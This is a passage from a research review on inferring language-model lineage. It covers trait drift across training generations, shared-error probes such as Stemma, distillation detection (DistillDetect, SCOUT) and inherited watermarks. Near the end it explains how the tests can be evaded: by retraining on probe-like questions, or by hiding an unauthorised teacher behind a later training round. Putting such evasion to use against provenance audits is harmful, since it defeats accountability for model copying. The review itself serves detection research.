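|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, political bias | probably the previous model | yes | grew, then levelled off |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | mostly the initial model | often weak | usually held or faded |
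| Roe and colleagues, preferences | the previous model | often weak | usually grew |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | the initial model | often weak | mostly held |
| Vo and colleagues, owls | the initial model | no | faded slowly |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, seeded | the previous model | yes | grew unevenly |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, seeded | the initial model | yes | rose once, then fluctuated |

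Restarting from the initial model clearly limits growth under preference training, where Roe's team changed little else. It helped less with gender bias, since the gap widened in the restarted chains too. In the restarted seeded chain, nearly all of the increase came in the first generation, and later generations fluctuated around the new level. That looks more like a single shift than a bias that compounds over generations. But the gap kept widening for longer in the restarted few-shot chain, so this pattern is uncertain.

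Selection pressure is the other main difference. The preference chains applied it explicitly, because every round rewarded the newer model's answers. Text generation can also apply it unintentionally. GPT-2's continuations in the main test were deterministic, so they couldn't represent less likely choices in proportion to their probability. The biographies were sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours probable tokens by turning odds of $o$ into $o^{1/0.9}$. In a closed chain that copied its data perfectly, an 80% preference for one word over another would grow to 91% after five generations at this temperature.

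This may partly explain why the political and gender biases grew, but it can't be the whole explanation. The first version of Wang's paper reports growth under all three generation methods tested, and humans wrote roughly half of the text in the seeded biographies.

Whether a trait grows or fades also depends on whether the base model already had it. GPT-2 favoured the political right and Qwen favoured one gender in many professions, so each new round of training could build on an existing bias. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls, so every restart from it worked against the preference. These results fit the drift to a prior that Ren and colleagues predicted. Hopelessness is a counterexample, because the initial models scored only 2 to 4.5 out of 100 on it, yet some chains reached 83 or more. Most of those high-scoring models had collapsed into repetition, though, and may have been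 drifting towards repetitive text more than towards hopelessness.

More data mostly made traits steadier in Roe's imitation chains, but the amount needed depends on what the data contains. Bliss held steady with 250 answers that openly expressed it, while the owl preference lost almost half its strength in one step despite many thousands of number lists. Text that states a trait passes it on far better and is also far easier to filter.

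The studies measured different things, and even measures of the same trait can disagree. In the continued seeded biography chain, the score on one test of how strongly gender affects a model's probabilities doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, but the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 58% to 56%. A report that a bias "grew" therefore needs to specify the test and, as the owl experiment shows, the system prompt.

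None of these studies passed the same trait through both restarted and continued chains, with and without selection, at several dataset sizes. I expect such an experiment would show that continued weights and selection together are the most dangerous combination for traits that users like. I also expect that implanted traits with no support in the base model would usually fade without selection. The gender results make me less confident about biases that the base model already has.

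## Whether models that share mistakes share ancestors

The researchers who built those chains knew which model had trained which, but an outsider usually has only the finished models and their answers. The simplest way to reconstruct their ancestry is to measure how similar the models are overall, then have a program build a tree from the results.

### Trees built from overall similarity

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how common each variant of a gene is in each one. Yax and colleagues treated the opening words of a text as the gene and the token a model writes next as the variant. They took 128 openings from solutions to maths problems and had each model continue each opening 32 times. When models had tokenizers that split words differently, they compared the first four characters of the continuations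 instead.

Let $P_1(a\mid g)$ be the share of model 1's continuations of opening $g$ that begin with $a$. The similarity of two models is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance between them is $D=-\ln S$. Suppose there is only one opening, which one model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while another model does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then $S$ is $0.56/0.595$, or about 0.94, and the distance is 0.06. Two models that never write the same continuation have a similarity of zero and an infinite distance.

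Sampling too few continuations makes models look less similar than they are. If two continuations from a model have a 20% chance of matching, two batches of eight from that model will have a similarity of only about 0.67. With batches of 32, the similarity rises to 0.89.

Yax and colleagues fed the distances into neighbour-joining, the program that did fairly well on the artificial manuscripts. They first tried it on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed how they made them, and it recovered the true tree. With openings taken from computer code, the tree had the right shape but its root was in the wrong place.

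They then built trees for 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly grouped with their own families. Falcon, OPT, Pythia and some of the older GPT-3 models were mixed together, probably because they had trained on much of the same human writing. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had each trained on a version of Common Crawl. That overlap could explain the mixing even if none of the models had learned from another.

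Neighbour-joining also puts every model at the tip of a branch. This suits biology, where common ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still in use and appears in the tree as a cousin of the models made from it. Only 14 of the 45 closed models would continue a text exactly as given. The services behind the others wrap each prompt in extra tokens, so these models were in effect continuing different texts, and Yax and colleagues had to analyse them separately.

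*LLM DNA* applies the same idea to whole answers, on the grounds that the first few characters reveal little about longer passages. It puts 600 benchmark questions to each of 305 models and uses a separate model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It joins each model's lists and compresses them into one short vector, the model's "DNA". By definition, the distance between two models' vectors must be roughly proportional to the difference in their behaviour. A lightly fine-tuned model will therefore be close to its parent, but any two models that behave alike will also be close, whatever their origins. A tree built from these distances therefore can't show whether similar models share an ancestor.

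Much of that resemblance comes from ability. Yax and colleagues could use their similarity scores to predict models' performance on standard benchmarks, even for families they had left out when fitting the predictor. The predictions explained about half of the variation in performance. The similarity scores can therefore help estimate a model's ability with little computation, but two models can also look related because both are strong.

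In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option on 305 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up beside Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers concluded that shared answers reflect shared competence more than shared lineage. That result was almost inevitable, because their measure counted shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Opus was right on 86.9% of questions, Gemini on 90.5% and Sonnet on 80.3%. Even if all their mistakes were independent, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of questions, and Opus and Sonnet on only 70%. Manly and Rickert made the same mistake with the manuscripts of the *Canterbury Tales* when they counted agreements in correct readings.

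### The case for independent origin

Comparing only mistakes removes the effect of shared correct answers. This would help identify models with shared ancestors only if unrelated models rarely made the same mistakes, but they often do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, where questions have four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

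This greatly weakens each shared mistake as evidence. If a copy always repeats its source's choice, a shared wrong answer on HELM favours descent by a ratio of at most $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. Ten independent shared wrong answers would still give a combined ratio of about 165, but models' errors tend to cluster.

Kim and colleagues also asked which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared developer with 6.6. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with an increase of only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more than two average models. Someone who judged kinship from the raw agreement rate would therefore think two strong models from different companies were more closely related than two average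 models from the same company.

One pair of models on HELM agrees too closely for any of this to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 picked the same option on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, differing on about four. A Llama vision model and the Llama text model it was apparently built on agreed on only 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models. The two might share weights, one service might have passed its questions on to the other, or someone might have mixed up the leaderboard's records. The answers alone don't show which of these happened, but independent origin is about the least likely explanation.

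In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) earlier drew a family tree of 37 models from their shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Anthropic's models formed one group and most of the Llama models another. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct looked unlike every other model, including the base model it came from.

Part of the trouble may come from Bradley's score, which is how many standard deviations a pair's agreement was above chance. That number grows with the square root of how many questions both models missed. The pair with the fewest such questions had 994, and the typical pair had about 4,600. With the same excess agreement, the typical pair would score more than twice as high. Weak models miss more questions, so they tend to look more closely related than strong ones.

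Some apparent shared mistakes come from faulty questions or answer keys. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Investigators who use an answer key avoid the editor's circular reasoning only if the key is right, so the questions to check first are those where the most models agree on an answer the key marks wrong.

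Other mistakes happen because something about a wrong option makes models likely to choose it. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, asking each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and left only the options, it still chose some options much more often than others.

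Two recent benchmarks report the same convergence on wrong answers, but their figures should be read with care. In the Colombian test, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test built on proverbs, the most popular wrong option received more than 50% of the wrong answers even in Amharic, where the models were close to guessing. The paper compares this with the 33% that an even spread over three wrong options would give.

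The most popular wrong option is known only after the models have answered, so its share shouldn't be compared with an even spread. If ten models pick at random among three wrong options, the most popular one will get 49% of the answers on average. With five models, it will get 56%. Guessing alone could therefore explain the Amharic result. If Manrique and colleagues used the same measure, a question that only one model missed would count as perfect agreement. Their 87% is still probably too high to be chance, because on average between five and six of the 15 models got each missed question wrong.

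Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, have a better baseline. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate $h$, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If the two models are wrong at rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, then among the cases where at least one of them is wrong, the share in which they should give the same wrong answer by chance is

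$$E=\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i+p_j-p_i\,p_j}\,h$$

and the excess over chance is $\kappa=(\text{observed}-E)/(1-E)$. For instance, if one model is wrong 30% of the time, the other 20%, and $h$ is 0.6, they should match in about 8% of those cases. If they match in 20%, $\kappa$ is 0.13.

This is a numerical version of an editor's judgement about which slips are easy to make. Agreement in the data exceeded the baseline by about 0.14 on average, so attractive options don't account for all of it. But the formula uses each model's overall error rate and ignores that some questions are harder than others, so two unrelated models that both fail on the hard questions will also exceed the baseline.

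They also found that pairs of models shared more wrong answers when their ordinary prose had more structure in common, as measured by a compression program. On average, $\kappa$ was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most similar prose and 0.086 in the fifth with the least similar. The link remained after they allowed for ability and similarity of meaning. Common training text or descent could produce it, but they didn't test for either.

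Numerical estimates ought to be a stricter test than questions with four options, because there are far more ways to be wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up. They measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for other pairs, which is no real difference. It was somewhat higher, at 0.871, for pairs from the same generation of a family.

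All 15 models guessed too high for quantities below a million and too low for those above a billion, but this shared tendency explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors from question to question. A few questions with extremely large or small answers also inflated the correlations. More robust correlations were between 0.64 and 0.67, and were still between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed the effect of the shared tendency. The family comparison used the inflated correlations, so it may have hidden a real family resemblance. Two Qwen models of different sizes also can't be copies of each other's weights, so "family" here mostly means similar training by the same company. The study is good evidence that unrelated models err in the same direction, but much weaker evidence that ancestry leaves no trace in errors.

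Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key by looking for questions on which the models agreed closely with one another but not with the key. They found 29. Four had an answer that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 questions lowered the average error by only about 5%, so a faulty key wasn't the main cause of the errors.

Calling the origin of these shared mistakes "independent" is often slightly misleading, because the mistakes can have a common source. If two companies train on the same mistaken web page written by a person, their models will share the mistake although neither learned from the other. If both train on text that ChatGPT wrote, their models have a common ancestor, and a shared mistake may well have come from it. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same in both cases. The studies of correlated errors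 therefore show that the average shared mistake is poor evidence that one model descends from another, but they don't show that the mistakes arose separately.

### Selecting the mistakes that count

Philologists had the same problem and solved it by ignoring most shared errors. Zhang and colleagues do the same in Stemma. Their test needs the source model's probabilities, but only the text output of the suspect model. It starts with 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU and ends with 40 probes.

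They put every question to the source model four times and rotate the options, so that each option appears once under each letter. This matters because weak models often favour one letter. In the *ADAGE* tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model answered D 89.6% of the time, and two models with that habit would constantly share wrong answers. With rotation, a model that always answers D picks each option once and scores 25%, the same as guessing. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in which questions 24 models got right and wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letters when the options rotated, and it depended on a single small Llama model.

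A question becomes a candidate probe if it meets four conditions:

- The source model's usual answer is wrong.
- The source gives that same wrong answer in at least three of the four rotations (stability).
- Averaged over the rotations, the source rates that answer at least as probable as its best alternative (robustness).
- An unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, gives that answer in at most one of the four rotations (specificity).

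Two of these conditions, specificity and robustness, correspond closely to Chiesa's definition of a significant error. Specificity is meant to exclude mistakes that another model would make independently, and robustness excludes those that a little further training would correct. Stability is closer to checking that the manuscript really has the reading in question.

To choose among the candidates, Zhang and colleagues rank them by robustness minus half the rate at which Phi gives the same answer, with both on a standardised scale, and keep the top 40. They then put these to the suspect model in all four rotations. If $h_S(q)$ is the source's wrong answer to question $q$, and $\hat d_T(q,\pi)$ is the suspect's answer under rotation $\pi$, the score is the share of the 160 answers that match:

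$$A(S,T)=\frac{1}{160}\sum_{q}\sum_{\pi}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat d_T(q,\pi)=h_S(q)\right]$$

A reply from which no answer can be extracted counts as a mismatch.

One example shows how much selecting the questions helps. The source was Qwen2.5-7B, and the models tested for descent from it were its own instruction-tuned version and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the related model gave the source's answer 32 times and the unrelated one 21 times, so each agreement favoured descent by a ratio of about 1.5. On 40 selected questions, the related model agreed 39 times and the unrelated one 10 times, the number expected from guessing, which raised the ratio to 3.9.

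### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues assembled 56 public models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The models fall into seven groups, each containing a pre-trained model and seven others derived from it, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. The researchers chose two models in each group as sources and compared each source with all the other models. This gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related.

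The main measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A useless test gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Stemma got 0.967. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs (six) were wrongly identified as related, it detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

Changing how the suspect model was deployed made little difference. The researchers told models to act as a teacher or as Stephen Hawking, had them reason step by step, gave them retrieved passages, and varied the sampling temperature. Across 1,260 pairs that included these variants, the AUC was 0.995.

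They also tried the test with parts of the selection removed, which is the best available check of the stemmatic principle on models.

| Probes (always 40) | AUC | Related pairs detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Source's answer is wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Wrong answers that pass the filters | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked of those | 0.967 | 87.8% |

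Using only wrong answers tripled the detection rate, as Gaston Paris would have predicted. Using only a selected subset of those wrong answers then doubled the rate. So the average shared mistake was poor evidence of shared ancestry, as Kim's results also suggest, but the selected mistakes were good evidence.

The researchers applied all the filters in one step, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The gain could have come mainly from the specificity filter, which excludes mistakes that arise independently, or from the robustness filter, which excludes mistakes that fine-tuning tends to correct. Relying on a single outside model, Phi, to decide which mistakes are common seems to have made little difference. Replacing Phi with a model from another company changed the AUC by less than 0.01, and using three outside models together raised it only to 0.973.

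*ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar evidence to trace a model to a family instead of a single source. It maps the pattern of errors that distinguishes each family and compares a suspect model's answers with that pattern. Zang's team tracked 34 models this way, all made by fine-tuning, pruning or merging, which start from copied weights. They report that the method has some resistance to deliberate attempts to defeat it.

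### What the benchmark leaves open

Stemma's advantage over methods based on general similarity depends partly on how investigators query the models. The main alternative was Model Provenance Testing, published by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena in 2025, which gives the suspect and source models 5,000 prompts and counts how often both continue with the same token. Its AUC was only 0.556 in the main comparison, because many of the suspects received their prompts inside a chat template and the sources often did not. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model raw text instead, the AUC of Model Provenance Testing rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965.

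At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma still detected more related pairs on raw text than Nikolic's method did, 89.8% against 81.6%. Even this lead is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues may have put Nikolic's method at a disadvantage. The method sets its threshold by comparing the suspect with independently trained control models, but they used the raw agreement rate without the controls. It detected 87.8% of related pairs when the source was a pre-trained model and 93.9% when the source was instruction-tuned. Both figures are higher than the combined 81.6%, which suggests that the two kinds of source need different thresholds.

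Agreement in general is therefore weak evidence per question, but it can identify a source if there are thousands of questions and the models receive identical text. Significant errors work nearly as well with only 40 questions and don't require identical prompts. This makes them much more practical for testing commercial chat services, which usually don't accept raw text.

The benchmark leaves out the strongest current models, for which shared mistakes that arise independently are the biggest problem. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree most on their errors. Phi-3.5-mini is a small model and may not give a wrong answer that every strong model gives, so such a mistake could pass the specificity filter. Strong models also make few mistakes on MMLU, and a larger share of those will come from faulty questions. Stemma did worse when the researchers started from 1,000 questions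 instead of 3,000, presumably because there were fewer useful mistakes to choose from. Harder questions should help. The test worked almost as well with MMLU-Pro as with MMLU, detecting 85.7% of related pairs, but it detected only 58.2% with CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions whose right answers are less clear-cut.

Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the source of the probes could evade it by retraining a model on similar questions. A developer might also do this by accident, because MMLU is public. A model trained on its questions and answers will give the right answers where its parent gave wrong ones, which would erase the evidence of descent. Investigators could avoid both problems by writing private questions.

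A 1% false positive rate is less reassuring in a large search than in a dispute over two particular models. If one pair in 1,000 is related, a test with Stemma's detection rate would produce about eleven false matches for every true one. The researchers set the 1% threshold using the benchmark's own labels, but an investigator would have to set it before knowing which models are related. The 770 pairs also come from only seven lineages. Zhang and colleagues say that a high score shouldn't be the sole basis for an accusation.

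The labels matter most for tracing models through their training text. A pair counts as related only if both models belong to the same group. Six of the seven groups include a distilled model, and the researchers grouped each one with the base model that supplied its weights. One is a Mistral model whose name indicates that it learned from a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark treats it as related to Mistral and unrelated to every Qwen model. If it had picked up mistakes from its teacher that the Qwen models in the benchmark share, correctly matching it to them would have counted as a false positive.

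Other "unrelated" pairs may also share a teacher. OLMo 2 learned from GPT-4o's responses, and any other model in the benchmark that did so would share a source with it that isn't recorded in the labels. The results don't separate distilled models from the rest, so they can't show how often a student repeats its teacher's mistakes after learning only from text. They do establish that distinctive mistakes usually stay in the weights through ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression.

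## Whether a model's teachers can be identified when its ancestry is mixed

The Stemma benchmark grouped each distilled model with the model that supplied its weights. Finding the model that supplied its training text is harder. A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's distinctive mistakes. A student that learned only from text has none of its teacher's weights and keeps the knowledge and many of the errors of its own base model. The teacher's influence appears only as a change in what the student tends to write, and much of that change, such as more frequent numbered lists, could have come from almost any assistant's answers.

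Rawat and colleagues trained small student models on text from known teachers, then tried to identify each teacher from four candidates by checking which candidate's text the student gave the highest probability. This never gave the right answer for students of Qwen3-8B or of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Some models write more predictable text than others, and every student gives that text a high probability.

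### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Their solution, DistillDetect, measures how much the student has changed. It needs a reference model $R$, ideally the student's own checkpoint from before the distillation. Let $\ell_M(y)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that model $M$ gives to a text $y$. If $y_k$ is text by candidate $k$, the candidate's score is

$$f_k=\ell_R(y_k)-\ell_S(y_k)$$

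and the candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. Suppose the student's loss is 0.6 on candidate A's text and 0.9 on B's, while the reference's losses were 0.7 and 1.2. The student finds A's text more probable, but it has improved by 0.3 on B's and only 0.1 on A's, so B is the better suspect.

This method identified the teacher of each of the 19 students in the controlled test. In one series of checkpoints, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from R1's text.

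DistillDetect depends heavily on seeing the teacher's reasoning, though. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. An outsider would face the same problem with a student trained on reasoning that the teacher's owner keeps hidden. OpenAI says the campaign it disrupted was trying to extract such reasoning. DistillDetect also had difficulty when the teacher had been given unusual instructions. When Llama 3.3 had been told to write its solutions in a special format, DistillDetect recognised it as the teacher of only two of four students.

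Deciding whether the teacher is among the candidates at all requires a threshold, and thresholds transferred poorly between teachers. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but 61% when they set it without any students of the teacher in question.

### Recognising a teacher by its syntax

Investigators often have no earlier checkpoint and no access to probabilities. Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation. It uses only the text of the suspect's and candidate teachers' responses to the same set of prompts, which numbered 200 in the main tests.

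SCOUT takes the first 2,000 characters of each answer and replaces every word with its part of speech, keeping punctuation and symbols. It then counts every run of three, four or five labels. For example, "Let me try" becomes verb-pronoun-verb, a run that Qwen3-8B uses far more than the other models. GPT-OSS drops articles and subjects ("Need third", "Thus answer:"), and Llama 3.3 starts steps with numbered headings. The labels discard most of the subject matter, so the same patterns can appear in a student's answers on other subjects.

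SCOUT averages the counts over all the prompts to give each candidate a profile. It then removes patterns that all the candidates use about equally, since these don't help tell the candidates apart. For each pattern, it divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their mean, then drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest ratios.

The next step compares each of the suspect's answers with each profile. The distance $\delta_i(S,T_k)$ between the answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $k$'s profile is one minus their cosine similarity. Raw distances can mislead, because some candidates write in a style close to everyone's. SCOUT therefore calculates how far the *other candidates'* answers are from the same profile. If $\mu_i(T_k)$ is their average distance on that prompt and $\sigma(T_k)$ is the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts, the score is

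$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)}{\sigma(T_k)}$$

and the lowest score wins. For example, suppose a suspect is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from B. The other candidates average 0.32 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.50 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The scores are −0.4 for A and −1.5 for B. Nearly everyone writes a bit like A, but few write like B, so the resemblance to B is stronger evidence.

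SCOUT can give no answer if the two lowest scores are too close. The researchers set the required gap using students whose teachers they knew. In controlled tests just after distillation, SCOUT identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, it never named another model instead.

### The twelve descendants of R1

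The harder test used the twelve public models that other developers made by further training two of R1's distilled students. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1 on two sets of maths prompts (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and two sets of conversation prompts (OASST1 and Dolly). There were ten candidates each time.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
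| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Language model as judge (Mistral) | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model as judge (Solar) | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier is an earlier method by Wadhwa and colleagues that also uses parts of speech. It learns to assign individual answers to candidates, whereas SCOUT combines many answers into a profile. The judges were commercial models that Jang's team asked to pick the candidate with the most similar style.

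DistillDetect's second row shows the result of using the wrong checkpoint. The distilled parent had already learned from R1, so subtracting its probabilities removes most of R1's contribution and leaves mainly the effect of later training. An outsider could easily make this mistake, since developers don't always disclose that a checkpoint was distilled. The failures on conversation are harder to explain. Perhaps the original Qwen2.5-Math models had barely learned to converse, so distillation raised the probability they assigned to any assistant's conversation.

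SCOUT's perfect score is limited evidence that it can recognise many different cases of distillation, because all twelve models came from two parents. The test is stronger evidence that R1's habits persisted through many kinds of later training. SCOUT also had to choose one of the ten candidates for every model. It did not always choose R1, though, and picked other candidates for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which had never learned from R1.

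The conversation results also depend on how many patterns SCOUT removes, so the maths results are more reliable. On the maths prompts, SCOUT traced all twelve models to R1 at every setting the researchers tried, from no filtering to removing half the patterns. On OASST1, it did so only when it removed 10% or 15%. At 5% it traced five of the twelve, and at 25% only one. The researchers used 15% throughout. It is somewhat reassuring that 10% and 15% also worked best in the controlled tests, but someone investigating a new model couldn't be sure that the same setting would work.

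### Other ways to detect distillation

Investigators can also look for similarities in how models are organised internally. Some models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare which experts handle which subjects and which experts work together. For models without visible routing, they train a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each one and compare the imitators. They report over 94% accuracy in identifying which of two models trained on the same subject had been distilled from R1. This is easier than the problem facing an investigator with a single suspect, who has no such pair to compare.

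In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to identify the teachers of image models. They use the student's weights to generate inputs that the student classifies confidently, then look for the candidate teacher whose outputs on those inputs best match the student's. This doesn't need the original training data, but it again requires a list of candidates. For text-to-image models, they use an empty prompt instead of generated inputs.

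### Marks placed in advance

A teacher's owner can avoid some of this guesswork by marking the text before anyone trains on it. In the most common kind of watermark, a secret key and the previous token together select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model slightly raises the probability of green tokens. If the list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, about a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. Someone with the key counts the green tokens $G$ among $T$ and calculates

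$$z=\frac{G-0.25\,T}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times T}}$$

With 130 green tokens out of 400, $z$ is about 3.5, which is very unlikely by chance. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues found that a student language model trained on watermarked text can learn the preference for green tokens and show it in its own writing.

In *GenoTrace*, Yang and Liu (2026) tested this with models that write DNA sequences. A teacher with 500 million parameters wrote 2,000 watermarked sequences, and the researchers replaced a quarter of them with real DNA before training a student a fifth of the teacher's size. They added no watermark to the student's own output, but the detector flagged 92.3% of its sequences. A version that varied the watermark's strength according to the genetic code reached 94.5% and was much harder to remove. When the researchers used the watermark key to replace marked tokens, the detector still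 flagged 49% of sequences with this version, compared with none in the single run available for the ordinary watermark.

The mark also passed through an extra stage of training. Where the teacher had been fine-tuned on marked sequences, the detector flagged 95.3% of the student's output, compared with 9.8% for the unmarked control. The threshold was supposed to give false positives only 1% of the time, but in tests with DNA from five organisms, the detector flagged 7.5% to 10.7% of sequences from students of unmarked teachers. One flagged sequence is therefore weaker evidence of inheritance than intended, because students of marked teachers produce flagged sequences about ten times as often as students of unmarked teachers, rather than nearly a hundred times as often. Many sequences together could still make a strong case, but only if the investigator first measures how often unmarked models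 trigger the detector.

A watermark is close to an ideal significant error, since an unrelated model is unlikely to favor the tokens chosen by someone else's secret key. But it works only if the owner added it beforehand, and it can damage the output. The stronger mark cut from 54% to 17% the share of the DNA that could be read as a gene. Yang and Liu also found that the watermark did not transfer reliably when the student split sequences into tokens differently from the teacher. This could be a serious obstacle for text, because companies usually have their own tokenizers. Rawat and colleagues add that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks in language models.

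### Several teachers

Nearly all of these tests assume one teacher, but a developer may train a student on text from several teachers, merge the weights of different models, or further train a distilled model on another model's text. Web crawls also add text from unknown models to pre-training data.

Merged weights are the easiest of these to untangle, at least in principle. Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that have the same base $\theta_0$:

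$$\theta_m=\theta_0+a(\theta_1-\theta_0)+b(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

An investigator who has all four sets of weights can solve for $a$ and $b$, because each of the billions of weights supplies an equation and there are only two unknowns. Further training would make the estimates less accurate, but they might still be usable. The proportions of a mixed ancestry can rarely be calculated like this. The method doesn't work for a student trained on its teachers' text, because the student doesn't store their contributions as separate quantities that add up.

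Dream-7B is a documented example of a model with two teachers. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its instruction data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues measured how much closer it was to each of these models than to the average of the other candidates. Both margins rose after instruction training and remained above their original level in four later versions of the model.

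That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two teachers to measure. Each margin compares one candidate with the average of the rest, so the thirteen margins must add up to zero and can't all rise together. But the margins of several uninvolved models could have risen along with those of the two real teachers. A proper test would check whether the margins of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose more than those of the other eleven.

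SCOUT's rule for abstaining also makes it harder to identify several teachers. It accepts the leading candidate only when the runner-up is well behind, so two teachers that contributed equally could easily score too close together for SCOUT to name either. DistillDetect has the same problem because it also requires a clear lead. The DistillDetect paper also raises an unresolved case in which one model writes the training text and another paraphrases it. The student might resemble the writer, the paraphraser, both or neither.

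Web data causes a less obvious form of contamination, since two models can both resemble ChatGPT just because the pages they trained on contained its text. Li and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data behave alike even without distillation. A reference checkpoint of the model that had already trained on the same pages would help, because subtracting its probabilities from the finished model's removes what both learned from those pages. A method that uses only the finished model's text can't make this correction.

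### A later teacher can hide an earlier one

Jang and colleagues tested what happens when a student changes teachers. They took 18 students of known teachers and trained each one again on 800 answers from a different teacher, using two alternative teachers per student for a total of 36 cases. After 5% of the second round, or 40 answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 cases. After 15% it did so in 33, and from 25% onwards in all 36. It never switched to another teacher when the second round used more text from the original one.

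The first teacher might still have ranked second. To check, the researchers ran 18 more cases with the new teacher removed from the list of candidates. Early in the second round, SCOUT still identified the first teacher in every case. By the end, it did so in six, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

These students were small and had learned from only about 1,000 answers by their first teacher. A teacher that supplied hundreds of thousands might be much harder to hide. But the result suggests that developers could easily conceal unauthorised distillation by finishing training on text from a model that anyone may use. Students that moved to a stronger second teacher improved on two maths tests, while those that moved to a weaker one typically lost between 10 and 14 percentage points.

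This also clarifies the result for R1's twelve descendants. None of them had a new teacher whose text could replace R1's habits.

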